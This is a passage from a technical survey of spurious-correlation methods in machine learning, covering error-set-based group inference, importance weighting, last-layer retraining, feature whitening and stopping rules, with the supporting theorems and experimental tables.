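The core feature is the one whose relation to the label stays the same, so it is shape in one version and colour in the other. After merging, the two versions have identical training distributions. In both, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85% of the time, independently of each other given the label.

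A first-stage model therefore produces the same error set in both versions, apart from random variation. In the shape version, the minority is the 15% of examples whose colour contradicts the label, and in the colour version it is the 25% whose shape contradicts the label. Only 3.75% of examples belong to both minorities, so an error set that exactly matches the minority in the shape version has a recall of 15% and a precision of 25% in the colour version. Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues generalises the example by showing that, for any process that generated the training data, another process could have produced the same distribution with a different core feature that includes part of the original shortcut.

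They also trained networks on both versions and tested them on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses known environments to look for features with a stable relation to the label. EIIL, explained below, tries to infer the environments.

| Method | Environments known? | Test accuracy, shape version | Test accuracy, colour version |
|---|---|---|---|
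| Training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without environment labels did well on one version and badly on the other.

The shortcut in this example is informative. If the shortcut is redundant and the core feature determines the label, the two are no longer interchangeable, because only the core feature predicts every label correctly. But we have to assume that the core feature determines the label. In Waterbirds, for example, the labels could in principle have been generated from the backgrounds with 5% noise, and the birds from the labels. An overparameterised network can also predict every training label by memorising, so in practice a perfect fit does not identify the core feature.

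Bias amplification schemes break the symmetry differently, by assuming that the network learns the shortcut first. Lin and colleagues point out that error-based methods need a first model that relies heavily or entirely on the shortcut, and that nothing guarantees this. Whether the assumption holds depends on the network as well as the data, so changing the architecture or the learning rate could change which examples the method treats as the minority.

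### Inferring groups from a biased model

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) showed what a completely biased reference model would make possible. The method, EIIL, starts with a fixed reference model, usually an ordinary one. It assigns each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjusts these probabilities to make the reference model as inconsistent as possible between the two. A second model then trains on the inferred environments, using IRM or a method that minimises the worst group's loss.

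EIIL measures inconsistency by multiplying the reference model's output by a factor and calculating the derivative of each environment's loss with respect to that factor. Suppose ρ = 0.05 and the reference model outputs a·log((1 − ρ)/ρ), the best prediction from the shortcut alone. The derivative over the whole training set is zero. If one environment contains the majority and the other the minority, the derivatives are −0.14 and +0.14, because a larger factor would lower the majority's loss and raise the minority's. Separating the examples by class instead gives zero in both environments if the classes are balanced and have the same minority share.

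Proposition 1 of Creager and colleagues covers binary features and labels. It shows that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, splitting the examples by whether they agree with the shortcut violates invariance as much as possible. This split separates the majority from the minority exactly. If the reference model uses both features, the guarantee no longer applies, though the inferred environments may still be useful, as they were on Waterbirds.

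In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 7.6% to 59.4% when the core feature matched the label 80% of the time and the shortcut 95% on average. When the core feature matched 90% of the time and the shortcut about 85%, EIIL lowered that accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%. They suggest that the reference model may have learned both features.

Their own method, ZIN, infers environments from extra information, such as the time or place at which someone collected each example. Their theory requires two conditions:

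- Once the core feature is known, no partition based on the extra information helps to predict the label.
- For every shortcut, some partition does change how well the shortcut predicts the label.

Each condition is necessary as well as part of a sufficient set. Methods such as EIIL, which can assign each training example to an environment independently, violate the condition on the core feature because the assignment can carry information about the label. An error set also depends on the labels. But if the core feature determines the label, no partition can add information about the label, so both conditions hold for an ideal error set. The ZIN theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that every feature adds information to the others, which excludes redundant shortcuts.

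The extra information also has to be informative enough. On a CelebA task with smiling as the label and gender as the shortcut, ordinary training had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN had the same accuracy with one additional facial attribute, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

### The right time to stop

Without environment labels, a proof has to show that, for some period, the network has learned the shortcut but has not yet fitted the minority. The XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar comes closest for ordinary training. Its accuracy bounds imply that the examples misclassified at the end of the training run it analyzes identify the minority with a recall of at least 1 − d^(−C) and a precision of at least about 1 − d^(−C)/ρ, where d is the number of coordinates and C is a large constant. But the theorem requires a vanishing minority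 share ρ.

When the minority's share of the data is constant, their analysis of Phase I is more useful, because the examples misclassified at the end of that phase are almost exactly the minority group. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest training the first model in Just Train Twice for at least the length of Phase I, about log log(d)/η steps at learning rate η, because its errors may have little to do with the minority before then. The proof shows that this many steps are enough, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail.

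A result about average behaviour cannot establish such a lower bound. For instance, Fazla and Hashemi prove that early minority margins are negative on average over random initial weights. In a single network that starts with random, non-zero outputs, those outputs would at first outweigh the small effect of training, so the error set would be close to random.

The latest useful stopping time is less certain. In the idealised one-unit calculation for XOR, the network starts to classify the minority correctly after a time of order log(d)/η, so the useful period grows with d. But that calculation, like the theorem, assumes a new batch of examples at every step. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly might memorise the minority sooner.

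### When the network learns both features together

The useful period may not exist. In a counterexample from Qiu and colleagues, each feature is the sign of a staircase function (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on), with zero counted as positive, and its degree k is the number of terms. A network learns the core feature and the shortcut together in this case.

The network starts learning both features at once because the shortcut's initial signal is no stronger than the core feature's, even though the shortcut is simpler overall. If the coordinates are random signs, the successive products are also independent random signs. Each feature is therefore a majority vote among k independent signs, one of which is its first coordinate, x₁. In the experiment, the core staircase had degree 14, the shortcut had degree 10, and ρ was 0.1. The first coordinate of the core staircase then has a correlation of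 about 0.20 with the label, and the first coordinate of the shortcut about 0.18.

Qiu and colleagues trained on 60,000 such examples and inferred the minority after every pass through the data, using both Just Train Twice and SPARE. They measured each inferred group's precision and its Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both the inferred and the true minority divided by the number in either. Both methods identified the minority well on parity data. On the staircases, the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 after every pass, so precision and recall never both reached two thirds. The same happened with pairs of photographs in which cats and dogs were the core feature, trucks and cars were the shortcut, and ρ was 0.05.

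Even the best of these inferred groups did not help. When Qiu and colleagues trained again with extra copies of the examples in that group, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the photographs. They also measured the correlation between predictions and the core feature on balanced data, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the staircases, ordinary training scored 0.56, while the debiasing methods scored between −0.31 and 0.28. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data gave 0.62, so the network had learned useful features that debiasing with its error set did not exploit.

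These experiments used early stopping, not auxiliary variables, but auxiliary variables would probably not make the method work either. In the two-feature model, they never raise the shortcut's relative weight above its value after the first gradient step, and here the first step does not favour the shortcut.

Yang and colleagues prove that a model's outputs early in training separate the groups. Their result offers a partial alternative, because clustering those outputs can find a minority group that the model classifies correctly by a small margin. The shortcut must still have a substantial effect on the output.

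### Difficult and mislabelled examples

A model can depend entirely on the shortcut and still have an impure error set. Some photographs of birds on water show very little water, and a model that uses only the background will misclassify some of them. To see how large this effect can be, suppose the model sees the shortcut a with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Its output is this noisy value plus c·y, where c is the contribution of a noiseless core feature. With ρ = 0.05, the error set has these properties:

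| Noise in the shortcut, σ | Core contribution, c | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 98% | 69% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 92% | 91% |

The last row shows that when the shortcut is noisy, a model that depends on it entirely may give a worse error set than a moderately amplified one. A small contribution from the core feature corrects most of the errors on difficult majority examples while leaving most minority examples misclassified.

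Mislabelled examples complicate the definition of the minority group. If the minority consists of all examples whose shortcut contradicts the recorded label, it includes every mislabelled majority example. A model that uses only the shortcut would then achieve perfect precision and recall, even though many of its errors came from wrong labels. A useful theorem therefore has to define the minority by the true label. Under that definition, a shortcut-only model with ρ = 0.05 can reach 90% precision only if at most about 0.6% of the labels are wrong.

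If the examples with the highest loss were selected instead of all the misclassified ones, the model would only need to rank minority examples above majority ones, whatever the signs of their margins. Qiu and colleagues found that minority examples do tend to rank higher, but in their comparison they selected exactly as many examples as the minority contained, a number that someone who does not know the shortcut would not have. Mislabelled examples would also remain near the top of the ranking.

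### Several shortcuts

Real images often contain more than one shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi's analysis suggests what could happen with several shortcuts, because they assume that the core feature and the shortcut have separate subnetworks whose contributions to the margin add up.

Their memorisation-guided method also uses two models. After each pass in training the first, they set each example's weight to e^(−ℓ/M), where ℓ is the example's loss and M is the median loss. If M = 0.3, an example with a loss of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.37, and one with a loss of 1.5 gets 0.007. Examples that contradict what the first model has already learned thus have almost no effect on its training, which amplifies its bias.

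They then freeze the first model and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's predicted probabilities to its outputs. If the first model gives the shortcut's class a probability of 0.95, majority examples start with a weight of 0.05 in the second model's gradient and minority examples start with 0.95. With ρ = 0.05, the two groups' contributions through the shortcut cancel, so the second model initially gains nothing by learning the shortcut again.

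The method sums each example's loss over training, separately for the two models, to estimate how difficult the example's shortcut and core feature are. It then uses both scores to select a smaller training set, rather than treating the first model's errors as a single list of minority examples. Fazla and Hashemi report that on Waterbirds, ordinary training on a 10% subset chosen this way raised worst-group accuracy by about 11% over a standard model. Their theorem about early margins applies to ordinary training and does not cover the changing weights.

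The additive assumption makes it easy to extend their calculation to two shortcuts, a₁ and a₂, with strengths β₁ and β₂. At the start of training, expected margins grow in proportion to

β_c ± (1 − 2ρ₁)β₁ ± (1 − 2ρ₂)β₂,

where β_c is the strength of the core feature, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the fractions of examples that contradict each shortcut, and each sign is positive if that shortcut agrees with the label. Let β_c = 1 and ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.05, and let the shortcuts be independent given the label. The table shows the initial growth of the margin, and the model misclassifies the groups with negative values.

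| β₁ | β₂ | Contradicts a₁ only (4.75%) | Contradicts a₂ only (4.75%) | Contradicts both (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.8 | 2.8 | −4.4 |

At strength 2, either shortcut alone would produce an error set containing exactly the examples that contradict it. When both are present at that strength, the model classifies most of these examples correctly, because an example that contradicts one shortcut usually agrees with the other. The error set then contains only 0.25% of the training data, and fewer than 3% of the examples that contradict at least one shortcut. If a₁ is much stronger than a₂, the error set contains exactly the examples that contradict a₁, but a₂ still agrees with the label in 95% of them.

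Some evidence suggests that trained image models contain separate subnetworks. Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird prediction depended mainly on 135 units and the background prediction on 72, with only six units in both sets. However, the last layer can keep features separate even if earlier layers don't. The XOR proof also shows that a large shortcut weight can stop a unit from learning the core feature, and an additive kernel leaves out this interaction. Two shortcuts might interfere in the same way. The separability result of Yang and colleagues allows several minority groups, but each of their examples contains only one shortcut.

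### The missing theorem

The XOR model with a single shortcut is the most natural setting for proving that auxiliary variables work, because Phase I of the existing proof already allows a constant minority share. But LaBonte and Muthukumar use new examples at every step, so an auxiliary variable would be updated once and never affect training again. A theorem about BAM therefore has to let the network see the same examples repeatedly, so it also has to account for memorisation.

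In the two-feature linear model, every λ above a threshold eventually gives an exact error set. The corresponding theorem for a network that learns its own features would have four parts:

- **Data.** The training set contains n independent examples with d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, with no labelling errors. The shortcut x₃ contradicts the label with a fixed probability ρ between 0 and ½, and the other coordinates are random.
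- **Network.** A two-layer ReLU network, wide enough to memorise the training set, starts from small random weights. Gradient descent trains both layers and the auxiliary variables b_i on the logistic loss of f(x_i) + λb_i, reusing the same n examples.
- **Range.** There are explicit limits λ_min < λ_max and T_min < T_max, depending on n, d and ρ, such that the error bound holds for every λ and every stopping time T between them. To prove that amplification helps, T_max must also be later than the last stopping time that works with λ = 0.
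- **Error bound.** With probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the initial weights, f alone misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the minority training examples. The number of majority examples it misclassifies is at most ε times the size of the minority. Precision and recall are then both at least 1 − ε, and both δ and ε tend to zero as d grows.

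## When does training on the error set remove the dependence?

Even if the first model's error set is exactly the minority group, the second stage still has to train a model that uses the core feature, usually by giving these examples extra weight in the loss. In an overparameterised model, this extra weight can lose its effect as training continues.

### Why extra weight wears off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights changed how often the network predicted each class. By the end, they had no clear effect. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted networks gave the same answer,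 compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initial weights. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which probably raises it a little.)

The weights applied to classes, not groups, and the data had no planted shortcut. The same thing happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases, but its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so weights can still matter a lot in a training run of normal length.

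The eventual result fits the maximum-margin theorem, which says that the limit of training does not depend on the example weights. When margins are large, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by μ is equivalent to lowering the margin m by log μ. For μ = 19, this lowers the margin by 2.9, which matters when margins are around 3 but hardly matters when they are around 300.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved how fast this happens for linear models on separable data. Up to a constant, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps is at most

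[log n + KL(p*‖q) + M] / (γ* log t),

where n is the number of examples, q contains the example weights, scaled to add up to 1, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and γ* is the largest achievable margin. The vector p* gives each example's share in determining the maximum-margin classifier, and KL measures how far q is from p*. The weights therefore affect the speed of convergence but not its destination.

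For neural networks, they prove that if the data are separable, the network with the lowest penalised loss approaches the same maximum margin as the penalty shrinks to zero, however the training examples are weighted. This holds for networks without bias terms whose output scales with a fixed power of the parameters. The result is weaker than the one for linear models because different networks could share that margin and still differ in how much they use the shortcut.

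### When the limit matters

Extra weight can still help if the maximum-margin classifier is already a good one. In the earlier example of statistical skew, gradient descent approaches a classifier that ignores the shortcut, but very slowly. Giving each minority example a weight of μ changes the minority margin to log(1 + 2μρt), and the shortcut weight now tends to

½ log((1 − ρ)/(μρ)).

With ρ = 0.05 and μ = 19, the two groups have equal total weight and the shortcut weight stays at zero throughout training. With μ = 140, the shortcut weight tends to −1.0, so for a long time the model relies on the reverse of the shortcut.

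When the model memorises the minority examples, the classifier that training converges to is itself poor. In the earlier example with five minority examples, the maximum-margin classifier gives a new minority example a margin of −0.38, whatever the value of μ. Some weights may even bring the model to this classifier sooner. In that example, p* puts 22% of the total weight on the minority, which makes up 5% of the data if there are 95 majority examples. Moderately raising the minority's weight therefore tightens the bound of Xu and colleagues, although a tighter upper bound does not prove faster convergence.

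### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights during training. Group DRO, for example, keeps raising the weight of groups with a high loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyses every method that assigns each example a weight at each step and then lowers the weighted average loss.

Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model trained with squared loss on n linearly independent inputs, where the model has more than n parameters. Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters can move only within the n-dimensional space that those inputs span. Exactly one point in that space fits all n labels. If the training error goes to zero, the parameters must converge to that point, however the examples were weighted during training.

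They illustrated this with six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed example weights and Group DRO all led a 784-parameter model to the same solution. They also proved that, for wide networks close to their linearisation, the eventual difference between reweighted and ordinary training shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −¼. The proof requires a small learning rate and example weights that settle at positive values.

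### Penalties and stopping times

Early stopping and strong weight decay both keep the parameters from growing indefinitely, so the theorems about the limit no longer apply. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty (weight decay) restored some of the effect of weighting the examples, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The result then depends on how strong the penalty is, and they ask how to choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting. Zhai and colleagues report that a penalty too small to noticeably reduce training accuracy does not help.

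Training the two-feature example with a ridge penalty shows why a penalty can help. The model's shortcut weight is proportional to 1 − 2ρ, and upweighting the minority examples replaces ρ with the minority's share of the total example weight. At μ = 19 that share is one half, so the shortcut weight is zero for any penalty strength.

BAM's second stage uses both controls. Li and colleagues set the L2 coefficient to 1 on Waterbirds, 0.1 on CelebA and MultiNLI, and 0.01 on CivilComments, and they choose the stopping point on validation data. The theorems about unlimited training therefore suggest that BAM depends on these settings, but they don't predict that it will fail.

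### Changing the tail of the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, keep the weights effective by changing the loss. Above a chosen margin β, their loss is

1/(m − β + 1)^α,

which falls much more slowly than e^(−m). They prove that on separable data, gradient descent on a linear model tends to the direction that minimises the sum of w_i/m_i^α, where w_i is the weight of example i and m_i is its margin under a weight vector of length 1. With this loss, a larger weight changes the ratio between margins, and that change does not fade as the margins grow.

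They then study a problem with imbalanced classes, in which one class has τ times as many examples as the other. They prove that with α = 1 and a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³ on the rarer class, the error on balanced test data has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the class means move apart, other things being equal. For τ = 10, that weight is between 500 and 2,000, whereas ordinary reweighting would use 10. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting.

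By a similar calculation, large weights are also needed in the case with five memorised minority examples and 95 majority examples. With α = 1, a weight of 19 on each minority example balances the groups, but the classifier still gets new minority examples wrong. It gets them right once that weight exceeds about 160, and its own weight on the shortcut reaches zero when the minority weight is about 2,300. Under logistic loss, no minority weight would be enough in the limit.

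Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss's exponential tail, but removing the tail is not enough, because Zhai and colleagues find the same failure with squared loss. On CelebA and an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over reweighted cross-entropy. Their theorem covers linear models and class imbalance, not shortcuts.

### Retraining only the last layer

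A network that depends on the shortcut may already have learned the core feature but give it too little weight in its last layer. Deep Feature Reweighting (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) therefore freezes every layer except the last, discards examples from a held-out set until the groups are equal in size, and fits a new linear classifier to the network's features. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) describe last-layer methods as remarkably effective, citing later work by Izmailov and colleagues.

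The separate subnetworks that Qiu and colleagues found help explain this success. Discarding examples also avoids the problem with weights. Byrd and Lipton found that discarding them clearly changed a network's predictions where reweighting did not.

Deep Feature Reweighting needs group labels for the held-out examples. Automatic Feature Reweighting comes closer to using an error set, because it weights the held-out examples by an ordinary model's predictions. It uses group labels for only part of the validation data.

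Last-layer retraining cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers do not represent. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, for a vanishing minority share, the XOR weights stay small throughout training. A new last layer would therefore probably have little XOR signal to use, though they do not prove this. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment with digits and photographs is direct evidence of the problem, because a new linear classifier reached only about half the accuracy of a network trained on photographs alone.

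The same distinction matters for bias amplification. Strongly amplifying the first model's bias should give a better error set, but the model may also have learned less of the core feature. Using its errors to retrain the last layer of another network avoids this trade-off, as long as that network has learned the core feature.

### Whitening the features

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a network's features. Holstege and colleagues show that such a probe can favour the shortcut simply because the shortcut's features vary more. To correct this, they whiten the features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.

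Let κ_k be the variance of the original features along direction k, and let v_k be the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The squared length that the maximum-margin classifier minimises is then

Σ v_k²/κ_k.

To produce the same variation in the model's output, a direction with a variance of 100 needs a hundredth of the squared weight that a direction with a variance of 1 needs. After whitening, both need the same. Minimising the total squared weight after whitening is equivalent to minimising the average squared margin while keeping every margin at least 1, so whitening also favours the equal margins that Puli and colleagues recommend.

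Their theorem concerns Gaussian data with a core feature, a shortcut multiplied by a scale A, and more coordinates of pure noise than training examples. Let σ² be the noise variance of both features before scaling, and let r = 1 − 2ρ. As the dataset grows, with a fixed ratio of noise coordinates to examples and equally common classes, the weights on the whitened data, converted back to the original coordinates, tend to

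w_c = (1 + σ² − r²)/D and w_s = rσ²/(AD), where D = (1 + σ²)² − r².

The shortcut's contribution, A·w_s, no longer depends on its scale. These limits are also the best weights under squared loss. With ρ = 0.05 and a noise variance of 0.1, the core feature contributes 0.73 and the shortcut contributes 0.23, the same as in the earlier example about variation within groups. Whitening removes the advantage the shortcut gets from its scale, but the shortcut still has an advantage because it helps average out noise in the core feature.

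With whitening, a probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5 points higher than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with each coordinate scaled separately. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words do not correspond to directions with high variance. It also improved Deep Feature Reweighting and Automatic Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds, but the differences on the other two datasets were not statistically significant.

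Whitening needs no group labels or error set, but it relies on the shortcut varying more than the core feature. Where the core feature varies more, whitening could make the probe worse.

### Continuing with the biased model

Just Train Twice starts its second stage with a new model, while BAM continues with the biased one. Li and colleagues compared the two on Waterbirds, using the same error sets. They fixed the auxiliary coefficient at 50 and tried 11 first-stage lengths from 10 to 120 passes, with three random seeds for each experiment. Continuing with the biased model gave a higher worst-group accuracy at every length. Li and colleagues suggest that what the model learned in the first stage helps it in the second.

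Linear theory predicts that, after unlimited training, it makes no difference whether the second stage starts from the biased model or a new one. With more parameters than examples and squared loss, every first-stage update is a sum of training inputs, even with auxiliary variables. Both models therefore start the second stage in the span of those inputs and end at the same solution. Under logistic loss, both approach the maximum-margin direction, and with an L2 penalty, both reach the loss's only minimum. Any advantage of one starting point over the other must come from stopping earlier, from features that the network changed during the first stage, or from both.

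One possible explanation is the choice of μ. If the error set were exactly the minority and μ = 140, minority examples, for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, would supply 88% of the total weight. The two-number model used earlier for gradient starvation, with core contribution c and shortcut contribution s, then gives the following values under logistic loss. Time is scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

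| Second-stage time | New model, c | New model, s | Biased model, c | Biased model, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 2.3 | −1.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 4.1 | −1.0 | 4.4 | −0.7 |

The new model learns the reversed shortcut. The biased model has to unlearn the original shortcut first, and at about time 16 it uses neither. Stopping training near that point could therefore leave it with little dependence on the shortcut. The biased model also learns the core feature faster, because it starts by confidently misclassifying the heavily weighted minority.

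If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when μ only balances the groups. At μ = 19, the new model in this calculation never uses the shortcut, while the biased one still has to unlearn it. Li and colleagues made their comparison only at μ = 50, 100 and 140.

Their other results do not settle the question. In a separate test of BAM on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 80.1% at μ = 20 and between 88.4% and 90.1% for μ from 70 to 180. But the smallest group has only 56 images and would need about 62 copies of each to match the largest group, so class imbalance alone could explain why large values of μ work better.

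A theory also has to account for the contrary finding by Qiu and colleagues that units with large shortcut weights rarely switch to the core feature. This should put a model that starts out biased at a disadvantage. The pretrained ResNet-50 may avoid this problem because it already has useful features for recognising birds.

### Stopping when the classes are equally accurate

Without group labels, someone using BAM also has to decide when to end the second stage. Li and colleagues propose stopping when validation accuracy differs least between classes. For more than two classes, they average the absolute difference over all pairs.

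| Dataset | BAM, group labels | BAM, class rule | JTT, group labels | JTT, class rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.2% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 83.5% | 80.1% | 78.7% | 75.4% |
| MultiNLI | 71.2% | 70.8% | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| CivilComments | 79.3% | 79.3% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The rule costs BAM at most 3.4 points of worst-group accuracy, much less than selecting models by average accuracy cost earlier methods on Waterbirds.

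Li and colleagues prove that if all group accuracies are within ε of one another, the class difference is at most ε, since a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. But a small class difference does not imply that the group accuracies are close. For example, if each class has 95% majority examples with 95% accuracy and 5% minority examples with 50% accuracy, both classes have an accuracy of 92.75%. The class difference is then zero, although the groups differ by 45 points. The difference is also zero for a model that guesses at random, and for a model that uses only the shortcut if both classes have the same minority share.

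The rule is therefore informative only when the model's error rate differs between classes. On Waterbirds, for example, the error set that Just Train Twice found implies that the first model was right on about 83% of the waterbirds in the training set and 98% of the landbirds. But most of that 15-point difference came from waterbirds on water, a majority group, so closing it would mainly correct the class imbalance.

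Li and colleagues also tested balanced classes with equal minority shares. They report that worst-group accuracy still tended to be higher when the class difference was lower, so perfectly symmetric failures may be uncommon in practice. On Waterbirds, though, the class difference sometimes fluctuated abnormally after 30 passes, when the model was learning nothing useful, so they had to ignore jumps of more than 10 points.

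### A bound based on precision and recall

A guarantee for the second stage would bound the final worst-group error using the error set's precision P and recall R. Part of the relationship is simple arithmetic. For the minority to supply half the total weight, the factor μ must be

μ = 1 + (1 − 2ρ)P / (ρR(2P − 1)).

With ρ = 0.05, a perfect error set needs μ = 19, while one with 70% precision and 70% recall needs μ = 46. If precision is 50% or lower, no μ is large enough, because the minority's share of the weight cannot exceed the larger of ρ and P. The error set from Just Train Twice has a precision of 46%, which is below this threshold.

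Equal total weight does not guarantee equal accuracy, so the theorem would have to show how the weights affect the network. For a given network and data distribution, it could state that, with high probability, the worst-group error exceeds the error reached with a perfect error set by at most a term that vanishes as precision and recall approach 1.

Precision and recall would have to be high within each class. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice found a larger share of the waterbirds on land than of the landbirds on water, a difference that its overall recall doesn't show. The bound would also need some restriction on which minority examples the error set misses, since the missed examples might be the ones that differ most from those it contains.

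The theorem would also have to specify the loss, the penalty, the stopping time and whether training continues from the biased model. If a linear model is trained indefinitely on separable data with logistic loss and no penalty, the final classifier does not depend on the error set, so better precision and recall could not improve the bound.
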